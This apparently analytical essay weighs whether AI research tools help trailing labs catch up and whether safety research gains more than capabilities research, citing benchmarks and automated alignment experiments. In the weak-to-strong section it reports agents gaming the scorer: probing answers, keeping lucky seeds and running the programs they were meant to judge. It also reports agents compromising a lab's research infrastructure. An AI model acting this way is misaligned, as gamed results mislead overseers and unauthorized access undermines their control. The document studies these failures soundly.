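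The documents that accompany new models have also become thinner. Google promised at an international summit in 2024 to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. A six-page card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Outsiders now know much more about how some Chinese models were trained than about some American ones. Epoch AI rates its estimates of training compute for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 as likely to be right, but it calls its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 speculative and has none for Gemini 3 Pro.

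MiniMax's paper on sparse attention and the GLM-5 report both came from Chinese companies that compete with better-funded American ones. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published another useful result in July with *EdgeBench* (2026), which follows five models as they work on 134 real-world tasks for 12 hours. Their average scores closely fit a simple curve:

score after *t* hours = *S* ÷ (1 + (*m*/*t*)^*b*)

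*S* is the score a model would approach with unlimited time, *m* is the number of hours it takes to get halfway there, and *b* sets the shape of the curve. Claude Opus 4.8 gets halfway to its limit of 55% in 0.8 hours. GLM-5.1 has a higher limit, 63%, but takes 4.8 hours to get halfway. After 12 hours, the formula gives about 51% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38% for GLM-5.1. Any company, including the American companies whose models ByteDance tested, can use such a curve to decide how long to leave an agent running.

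This openness may not last. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes companies going back and forth on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Baidu began releasing them after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving away from them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published an essay in 2024 calling open-source AI the path forward, but Meta has since wavered.

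### Who can use what they read

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who studied why companies do research, introduced the idea of absorptive capacity. It means a company's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability comes largely from doing related research oneself, so a company's own research pays off twice, through its results and through a better understanding of everyone else's. Their 1989 paper *Innovation and Learning* puts this in a formula. Leaving out knowledge from universities and other industries, it is:

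usable knowledge = own research + *γ* × *θ* × rivals' research

*θ* is the share of rivals' research that becomes public, and *γ* is the share of that public research that the company can absorb. Literature tools raise *γ*, and secrecy lowers *θ*.

One would expect literature-synthesis tools to help trailing developers more than leaders. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a trailing developer has done 1 unit of research and its rivals have done 10. Half of the rivals' work is public, and the developer can absorb 40% of that, so it has 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 units to work with. A tool that raises the absorbed share to 50% brings the total to 3.5, a gain of 17%. Now suppose a leader has done 10 units, and its trailing rival has done 1 and published 90% of it. Raising the leader's absorbed share from 80% to 90% increases its total by less than 1%.

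Secrecy can easily cancel the benefit. If the leaders respond by cutting the public share of their work from 50% to 40%, the trailing developer is back at 3 units. Better tools give leaders a reason to publish less, because a paper that every competitor's agent will find, summarize and compare with related work gives away more than one that few people read.

The formula gives all knowledge equal value, so it overstates the leaders' advantage. Leading labs have also taken ideas from trailing developers, and DeepSeek's published methods are well known for saving compute. Epoch AI points out that the big labs still follow the academic literature because it contains useful ideas.

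Reading tools also help with only part of absorption. An agent can explain a method to newcomers, but they still need the practical skills to make it work. Cohen and Levinthal would expect a company that has trained many large models to get more from the same report than one that hasn't.

### From a paper to a working result

Two benchmarks test how much of this remaining work agents can do. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and asked them to reproduce the experiments from scratch. The agents could browse the web but couldn't use the authors' code. One author of each paper helped write its marking scheme. The schemes contain 8,316 items in total, covering whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether it produced the published results.

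The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. The marking gives partial credit, so this is not the share of papers it reproduced. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. On a cheaper version of the test, which marks the code without running it, o1 scored 43.4% across the papers. However, its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so code that looks right is a fairly poor guide to whether a replication will work.

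Those scores are now largely out of date. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had outperformed all of OpenAI's earlier models on ten of the papers, and coding agents have improved a lot since. Snorkel AI's *PaperBench* (2026) describes a harder set of replication tasks, which suggests demand for a tougher test, though Snorkel AI is a data company with a product to promote.

CORE-Bench, from 2024, tests an easier task, in which agents receive a paper's code and data and must reproduce its published results. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved in December 2025. If he is right, rivals can replicate a developer's results with very little effort when it releases code along with the paper, but they still have substantial work to do when it releases only the paper.

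PaperBench also makes that work easier than it would be in practice. Papers leave out so much that Starace and colleagues had to give the agents a list of clarifications from the authors. A trailing developer can't expect such a list from a competitor. The experiments were also small. Starace and colleagues reran every submission on a single GPU with a 12-hour limit, so a high score would be weak evidence that an agent could reproduce a training run on thousands of chips.

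Literature tools could fill some of the gaps by finding missing details in related papers and code. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tries this by organizing knowledge from papers into graphs that include runnable code. But its evaluation uses the cheaper version of PaperBench, so even a large improvement would only show that agents wrote more convincing code.

### What papers leave out

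Literature agents cannot retrieve some of the most valuable details because they are not public. A company may say that it trained on web pages, code and books without giving the proportions, which can take many experiments to get right. It seldom lists the runs that failed, or explains how its engineers kept thousands of chips working when some broke down every day.

Determined outsiders can work out a lot even when labs publish less. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies followed within months, some using much less training compute. OpenAI had told them little about the method, but they now knew that it worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other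 runners managed soon after the first one had. Competitors can learn that a method works from a product launch, even if the company never publishes a paper, and they don't need a deep-research agent to do so.

Leading companies can use their agents on all the material they keep from outsiders. OpenAI has turned some of its own into a test of 20 problems, such as subtle bugs and unexplained drops in performance, that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. It gave its models the code, logs and experiment data from the time and had them look for the cause. GPT-5.2-Codex did about as well as its predecessor. OpenAI could also have its agents practise on thousands of such cases, whereas a university group would first have to make the same mistakes itself. Toner and colleagues note that the most realistic environments for testing AI research skills are copies of real ones, which are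 either proprietary or public enough that models may have trained on them.

Records of failed experiments are more useful to a company looking for the next improvement than to one copying a method already known to work, for which they matter little. Suppose there are ten promising ways to extend a published design, and the leader has already tried eight of them without success. The leader's agents can start with the other two. A trailing developer that tries the ten in random order needs about 3.7 tests on average to reach one of those two, even if its agents have read every paper in the field.

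Leading labs also have better models to do the reading. Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, adds that these companies' researchers learn early how to assign work to a model and when to step in, and keep some of that head start after everyone else gets access. Leading labs can also afford to run agents on a scale that smaller organizations can't. These advantages are plausible, but Mink points out that OpenAI's figures don't compare it with any competitor, so they can't show how large its advantage is.

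### How far behind the trailing developers are

Most estimates measure how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score as a new open-weight model. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which passed several thresholds in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the same approach with a single combined index. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, ran its own evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI compares models on its general index and, in *Open-weight models*, on hacking skills.

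| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general index | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
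| Raschka | December 2026 | best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | best American open-weight model | 6 months |

The lag tends to be longer on tests whose questions are secret. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. It nearly matched the leading models on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, scoring 90% to GPT-5.5's 96%. But on a secret CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers may have trained, deliberately or not, on the public questions or very similar ones.

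CAISI combines its results by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A 200-point advantage in estimated ability triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which makes its odds about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time, so a lag of eight months can make a large practical difference.

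Secret tests may also exaggerate the lag a little. To protect their questions, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the originals. Still, according to the LessWrong analysis, the gap is probably even larger on real work than on secret tests, because closed developers have more business customers and can learn from how those customers use the models.

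How Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 compares with leading American models depends on the task. In July it beat them in a test of web-page coding, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of hacking skills, found it significantly below the newest leading models. None of the estimates in the table measures skill at AI research, the skill that matters most for whether a lead sustains itself.

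The lag estimates also cover only public releases. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader's researchers use a model for two months before its release, a public lag of three months leaves a trailing developer's researchers with tools five months older.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. The LessWrong analysis finds that it was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months. On Raschka's index, however, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64. DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers is longer than most of the lags on public benchmarks, so by the time a paper appears, a trailing developer may already have matched the model that used the research.

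### Other ways to catch up

Reading published research is one of several ways a trailing developer can catch up, but compute probably matters most. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the developer of the GLM models) combined. Epoch AI therefore asks whether each way of catching up helps companies with little compute much more than companies with a lot.

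It doubts that trailing developers catch up by copying published methods. Leaders can copy them too, and a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn what works from other people's papers.

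Trailing developers can learn what papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, by hiring researchers from leading labs. But leading labs can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions also stay there.

Training on a rival's outputs, in which a developer asks a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, looks more effective. Around 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to other models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Small models can't learn everything this way. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI weakly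 guesses that the technique can make up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less. American companies want the government to regulate this technique, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026). They can also keep their best models to themselves.

Theft is harder to assess, because victims may not notice it and thieves don't publish their results. Stealing a copy of a model would remove that model's whole lead at once. Stolen experiment records would take longer to use, but a good literature agent could help the thief work through them.

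None of this evidence isolates what literature tools contribute. If they strongly favoured trailing developers, one might expect the lag to have shrunk after OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, but it grew, according to the LessWrong analysis. The leaders also had these tools, along with more chips and better coding agents, so this is only weak evidence against a large effect.

Under the more believable assumptions in the earlier arithmetic, a tool that makes reading five times as fast brings a year's progress forward by about 10 to 19 days. Even if trailing developers gained all of that and leaders gained nothing, closing a four-month lag would take roughly six to twelve years. A tool that finds one crucial paper could save much more time, but the paper would be just as useful to leaders.

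### Whether faster catch-up would be harmful

A lead gives a company time to be careful. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks is about 15% of the three-month lead that Raschka measured in December. The same pause would have used up most of a three-week lead, and the company might have been more reluctant to take it. Still, the top two models on Epoch AI's index in November came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so each probably feels more pressure from the other than from any developer months behind.

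Faster copying might even weaken the race, because being first is worth less if others catch up within weeks. Epoch AI regards research costs as the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, and a follower avoids some of those costs. Investors could put less money into new methods. They could also insist on more secrecy, which would protect the leader's profits, but outsiders would know less about what it is building.

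Wider access is the more concrete danger. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, and users can strip out its safeguards. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies can use the leading closed models to find and repair such flaws first. Open-weight models lag those models by six or seven months in hacking skills, so companies have about that long before anyone can download the same ability. Faster catch-up would shorten that time.

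However, a long lead concentrates power. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. Toner and colleagues worry that if AI research accelerates inside a few companies, outsiders will be less able to help manage the risks, and much of the acceleration could happen in secret. Trailing developers make it harder for any one company to set prices or decide who may use advanced AI. In July, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026).

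Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it controlled, confirmed one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its own set-up, and then showed that the model was further behind than DeepSeek's figures implied. With a closed model, outside evaluators depend on the access the company allows. But a trailing developer could close the gap and then stop releasing its weights, which would add to the competitive pressure on the leaders without giving outsiders new weights to examine.

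## Whether safety research gains more or less than capabilities research

A lead of several months makes AI safer only if someone uses those months for safety research. Research tools can change both how much time safety researchers have and how much they get done in it. Direct measurements are scarce, and in March 2026 Chan and colleagues considered it unclear whether AI was raising productivity more on safety teams or on other teams. The arguments on both sides therefore rest mostly on what safety and capabilities research involve, but two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 provide better evidence about one part of safety research.

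### Three ways to compare the gains

Safety research can gain "more" in three senses. Its researchers' output may grow by a larger percentage. It may gain more researcher-equivalents, each equal to the output of one person without the tools. Or the field may finish more safety work before a given capability arrives.

Suppose there are 100 capabilities researchers and ten safety researchers, and a tool raises their output by 10% and 30%. Safety has the larger proportional gain. But capabilities research gains ten researcher-equivalents and safety research only three, because so many more people work on capabilities. If a dangerous capability takes 300 researcher-years to develop, it arrives after 2.7 years instead of three, and safety researchers have done about 35 researcher-years of work by then instead of 30. The table compares this case with two others:

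| Gain in capabilities and in safety | Years until the capability arrives | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| no tool | 3 | 30 researcher-years |
| 10% and 30% | 2.7 | 35 |
| 20% and 20% | 2.5 | 30 |
| 20% and 10% | 2.5 | 27.5 |

The general rule is:

safety work done by arrival = old total × (safety multiplier ÷ capabilities multiplier)

How much safety work gets done in time depends on the proportional gains in safety and capabilities research, because the sizes of the two groups cancel out. Adding ten researcher-equivalents to capabilities and three to safety sounds alarming, but the difference between those numbers doesn't determine this.

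With equal gains, the safety total stays at 30 researcher-years, but everyone else has six months less to prepare. Chan and colleagues note that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and may not speed up when AI research does. A government that needs three years to write a law and to hire and train inspectors would be ready in time without the tool but late with it. Rapid progress could also push politicians to act sooner, though Chan and colleagues worry that they would act hastily. Even if capabilities research gains 10% and safety research gains 30%, institutions lose about three months, and someone has to decide whether five more researcher-years of safety work justify that loss.

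These totals weight every researcher-year equally. Some safety problems may be impossible to study before advanced models exist, in which case a month of work on the final model could be worth more than a year on its predecessors. Faster progress would shorten the time available to work on the final model in particular.

### Reasons to expect a larger gain for safety

Reading tools should help most where people read most, which may favor safety research because some safety researchers work mainly with written arguments. Suppose safety researchers spend a quarter of their time reading, capabilities researchers spend a tenth, and a tool makes everyone read five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, safety researchers would work 25% faster and capabilities researchers about 9% faster. However, nobody has measured how much time safety researchers spend reading, and many of them train and test models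 all day. Those who do work on arguments also need more than a summary. They need to know whether an agent has missed any important objections to a proposal, which is much harder to check than the objections it lists.

Safety research may also depend less on large experiments. If compute limits capabilities research as in the earlier square-root formula, a tool that makes everyone 20% more productive speeds up the search for better methods by only 9.5%. Safety researchers who need few chips would get the full 20% speedup, and the safety total would rise to about 33. This is probably the best argument for expecting safety to gain more. It doesn't apply to all safety work, because some failures appear only in the most capable models or during tasks that take an agent days. Capabilities researchers trying to improve performance on such long tasks also have to wait days for results, though.

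The safety literature is scattered across forums, company blogs and conference papers, so an agent that searches the whole web could help safety researchers more than people whose field is already well indexed. A tool limited to an academic database can have the opposite effect, as Elicit apparently did for one alignment researcher in 2022. The gain may also be smaller because safety is a small field in which many people already know each other's work.

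Experienced safety researchers are in short supply, and newcomers need their time. An agent can explain a paper, find earlier attempts at a problem and answer elementary questions, which leaves mentors free for harder ones. But newcomers need mentors most for advice on which problems are worth a year of work. Anthropic's TASTE evaluation suggests that models are weak at judging this, and newcomers are the least able to recognise bad advice.

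### Reasons to expect a smaller gain

Capabilities researchers usually have a score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), explains why alignment researchers often have none. They want to know whether a powerful model will do something harmful once it is in use, but they can't safely find out by using it. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real case. The paper calls such judgements "fuzzy" tasks because they have no clear criteria for success and experts may disagree about them.

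Carlsmith gives the best reply in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Some alignment research can draw on experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof, and AI can do a huge amount of that work first. The results can then help people automate the conceptual research that is harder to evaluate. Capabilities research also includes fuzzy tasks, such as choosing which experiments are worth the compute.

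Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic because safety researchers may not notice agents' mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether" before later experiments and theory corrected them, but a mistaken conclusion that an AI system is safe could lead a company to deploy it before anyone finds the error. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers are bad at catching. Training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. Other errors are unlike human ones, as when an agent names a file "scheming_test.py" and so might reveal to the model under test what the test is for.

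A literature-review agent could also summarise every paper correctly and still understate a risk by treating papers that rely on the same theory as independent evidence. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, and each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. An agent that starts at 50% and treats the papers as independent will put the risk at about 0.1%, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is, then the risk is about 10% (0.2 × 0.5, plus a tiny amount for the case where the theory is right), which is a hundred times higher.

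Human reviewers can make this mistake too. But agents based on the same model share more assumptions than a group of people does, and they produce many more papers to combine. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and its success would determine the score. If this worked, literature synthesis could help fix the problem.

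Safety research also has less published work for models to learn from, but a small literature has some advantages. In its April experiment, Anthropic had several agents share their findings. Giving each agent a complete copy to browse worked better than keyword search, because agents came across findings they wouldn't have known to look for. Browsing everything is easier with a few thousand safety papers than with all of machine learning. Agents also record their failed attempts, so a safety team could quickly build up the kind of evidence that published papers leave out.

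Money is another disadvantage for safety research. At the roughly $600 a day that OpenAI reported for its median researcher in mid-August, a safety nonprofit with ten researchers would spend about $1.5 million a year on tokens. Much useful work costs far less. In Anthropic's August experiment, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour. Safety research may even gain more than capabilities research from cheap labour, because it is so short of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. Capabilities teams more often lack the chips to test their ideas, and agents can't supply those.

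### The weak-to-strong experiment

Wen and colleagues tested what agents can do with a safety problem that has a score. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. As a small-scale version of this, researchers train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, which are often wrong. They hope the strong model will learn the task without copying the mistakes. They measure success as:

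gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If, hypothetically, the teacher scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, a student that scored 70% would have recovered half of the gap.

The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours. They proposed methods, ran experiments and read each other's findings, and they recovered 97% of the gap. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

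This was a large improvement, but the comparison was unequal because the agents worked for many more hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some used the repeated scoring to cheat, changing their answer to one question and seeing whether the score rose to learn the correct answer. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. In a coding version of the task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

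Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 97%. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another that did well on chat worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment rather than 97%, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that they failed to get the necessary information out of the larger model because they tried only the simplest way of asking for its preferences. Still, a method that depends on the details of two small models is of limited use for supervising a large one.

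The cost also understates how much people did, since they chose the problem, built the test and defined the score. The agents did much better when each started with a different research direction; otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Agents can therefore work on a safety problem much as they work on capabilities when it has a good score, but designing such a score for a new safety problem may itself be a fuzzy task.

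### Ten failures with benchmarks

Four months later, Anthropic tried the approach on problems that already had public tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and leaks of private information. Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed ways to train small models out of each one. A method counted only if it didn't significantly reduce the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

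The agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Their methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, submitted proposals for seven of the failures, and the agents did better on all seven. The agents took about six hours on average to surpass the best human proposal.

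The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure for each failure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Using the human average also exaggerates the difference. On deception, the agents closed about 85% of the gap and the six human proposals closed 20% on average, but according to Anthropic the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the results as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them, not as a direct comparison.

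The experiment also provides rare evidence about literature review in safety research. Before the other agents began, four "librarian" agents searched the web and wrote a survey of earlier methods. When Chen and colleagues left out the survey in the work on flattery, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Part of that difference may be noise, because each condition was run only once and the complete system scored 23.3% in another comparison. Removing internet access after the survey was written made no detectable difference, perhaps because the survey already contained what the agents needed.

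The literature also narrowed what the agents tried. On flattery, 98% of their methods followed one published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged sufficiently novel, the scores were as good or better. In separate simulated conversations, the novel method did much better than the usual one at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing flattery. A safety team that relies on literature agents might want to have some of them try ideas with no close precedent.

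To test the approach on a large model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This result is more encouraging than the April attempt at production scale, but the agent worked directly on the large model, so the test didn't show that methods developed on small models transfer to large ones. The score also covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

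Another version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The worst failures may be rare or too new to have a test. Each training run in this experiment took about 30 minutes, so agents could try hundreds of ideas. If a failure appears only during days of independent work, agents can try far fewer ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

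### Safety findings that also raise capabilities

Some safety research also speeds up capabilities research, as training on human feedback did. Work on the weak-to-strong problem might do the same, because a method that lets a model learn well from poor answers would reduce the need for expensive correct ones. The production test at Anthropic used data about which answers people find helpful, so a success would probably have improved the product too.

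Unsafe behaviour can also hold capabilities back. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that companies can't make good use of systems they can't control, whether for automated research or for customers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with extra restrictions. The computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Better alignment or security might have prevented the interruption, which would have helped both safety and the pace of capabilities research.

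On average, spillover may not matter much. In the example with gains of 10% and 30%, suppose half of the extra safety output also counts as capabilities research. The capability then arrives about two weeks earlier, and the safety total falls from 35.5 to 35.0 researcher-years. Safety research is too small a part of the field for ordinary results to change the overall pace much. A rare result like training on human feedback is different, because every capabilities researcher can use it.

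Safety research can look more productive than it is because some safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability, so scores rise as models get better, even without any safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024) therefore recommends that new safety benchmarks report how closely their scores correlate with capabilities. If agents optimise a benchmark that mostly measures general ability, their work may be counted as safety progress when it mainly improves capabilities.

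Alignment can also make models more useful to people with bad intentions, since a model that reliably follows instructions will follow theirs. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) doesn't consider this enough reason to give up on alignment, but recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of the risk. Literature agents could then use those assessments when comparing methods.

The agents' set-up could be more useful to capabilities research than any single finding. Anthropic has released the code for both experiments. A capabilities team could keep the loop of reading, proposing, training and scoring, and replace the safety tests with a measure of performance. The release saves safety researchers from having to build such a system themselves, but it does the same for anyone else trying to improve a measurable score.

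### Whether safety research can keep pace

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says this system could also do safety research. But in September 2026 the company wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and added that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Fortune reports that many safety experts share this doubt. OpenAI's statement is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it deserves some weight because the company has good commercial reasons to be reassuring.

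The difference matters more when speed-ups are large. Suppose agents make work with a clear score ten times as fast and don't help with anything else. If 80% of capabilities work and half of safety work can be scored this way, capabilities researchers become 3.6 times as productive and safety researchers 1.8 times. The capability in the example arrives after ten months instead of three years, and the safety total falls from 30 researcher-years to 15. But if scarce chips limit the capabilities speed-up to the square root of 3.6, about 1.9, and safety research needs few chips, the safety total is 29 researcher-years. The result depends at least as much on compute as on how easily agents can do safety research.

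For reading tools alone, the gains are much smaller, and safety research could plausibly gain slightly more or slightly less than capabilities research. The number of people working on safety matters more. In the example with gains of 10% and 30%, moving five of the 100 capabilities researchers to safety would raise the safety total from 35 researcher-years to 56, a far larger increase than the tool provides. This assumes the five would be as good at safety research as the people already doing it. The move would also delay the capability by about seven weeks.

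## How to measure which kind of research gains more

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. Five could help show whether safety or capabilities research gains more: scores on research tasks, trials comparing people with and without AI, staff surveys, headcount and performance by team, and records of how researchers spend their time. Most of the others concern oversight, spending and computing power.

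The most useful quantity is the ratio between the proportional gains in safety and capabilities research, since it determines how much safety work gets done before a given capability arrives. Measuring it requires first deciding which research counts as safety and which as capabilities.

### Labelling research that is both

A study could label research by its stated purpose, by the team that does it or by its effects. Authors state a purpose in the abstract, but some will mention safety because a funder or a conference likes it. Companies already know who works on which team, but team labels can mislead. For example, OpenAI's alignment team developed training on human feedback, which helped capabilities at least as much as safety. The effects matter most, but they may take years to appear.

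A query to a literature tool contains even less information about the searcher's purpose. Someone who searches for ways to stop models cheating on tests may be worried about catastrophe or have a coding agent that annoys customers by faking its results.

How a study classifies mixed cases can reverse its conclusion. Suppose a tool receives 50 queries about safety one month, 800 about capabilities and 150 that could be either. A year later the numbers are 60, 1,000 and 300. If the mixed queries count as safety, safety use has grown by 80% and capabilities use by 25%. If they count as capabilities, safety use has grown by 20% and capabilities use by 37%. Reporting the mixed queries separately at least lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on them.

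Random labelling errors tend to shrink a measured difference rather than reverse it. If safety research really speeds up 1.5 times as much as capabilities research, but a fifth of the projects under each label belong under the other, the measured ratio will be only about 1.28. A study can estimate the error rate by having two people label the same sample independently.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

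Another approach is to compare how much the research improves models' scores on safety benchmarks with how much it improves their scores on capability benchmarks. This works only if the two sets of benchmarks measure different things. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, tested whether they do.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of those scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a general capability score. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. In the table, a positive number means more capable models look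 safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding of long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoidance of common misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 78% |
| CrowS-Pairs | social stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | harmful behaviour in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | resistance to repeating the user's views | −67% |

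QuALITY and GPQA are in the table because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so several of these safety benchmarks were no more distinct from general ability than another capability test would be. ETHICS scores suggested that safety was keeping pace with capabilities, whereas the sycophancy test suggested it was getting worse.

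Ren and colleagues found that intuition was a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability. Two common measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had correlations with accuracy of 95.5% and 20.1% on the same language test.

A property that improves with capability can still be a valuable kind of safety. To separate the effect of safety research from that of general capability, evaluators could compare each model with others of similar capability. If such models usually score 70% on a safety test and a new one scores 80%, safety research may account for the extra ten points.

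Later benchmarks give mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as hacking, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that plan long computer tasks, more capable models were generally safer, though the comparison leaves out runs the agents failed to complete. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) uses human-rights scenarios and scores capability and harm separately. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points worse on harm.

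Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of metric. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, the model judges whether records of agents at work are unsafe. The share of harmless records that models recognized as harmless correlated at only 0.16 with scores on a general knowledge test. The average of that share and the share of unsafe records that models caught correlated at 0.71 with the same test.

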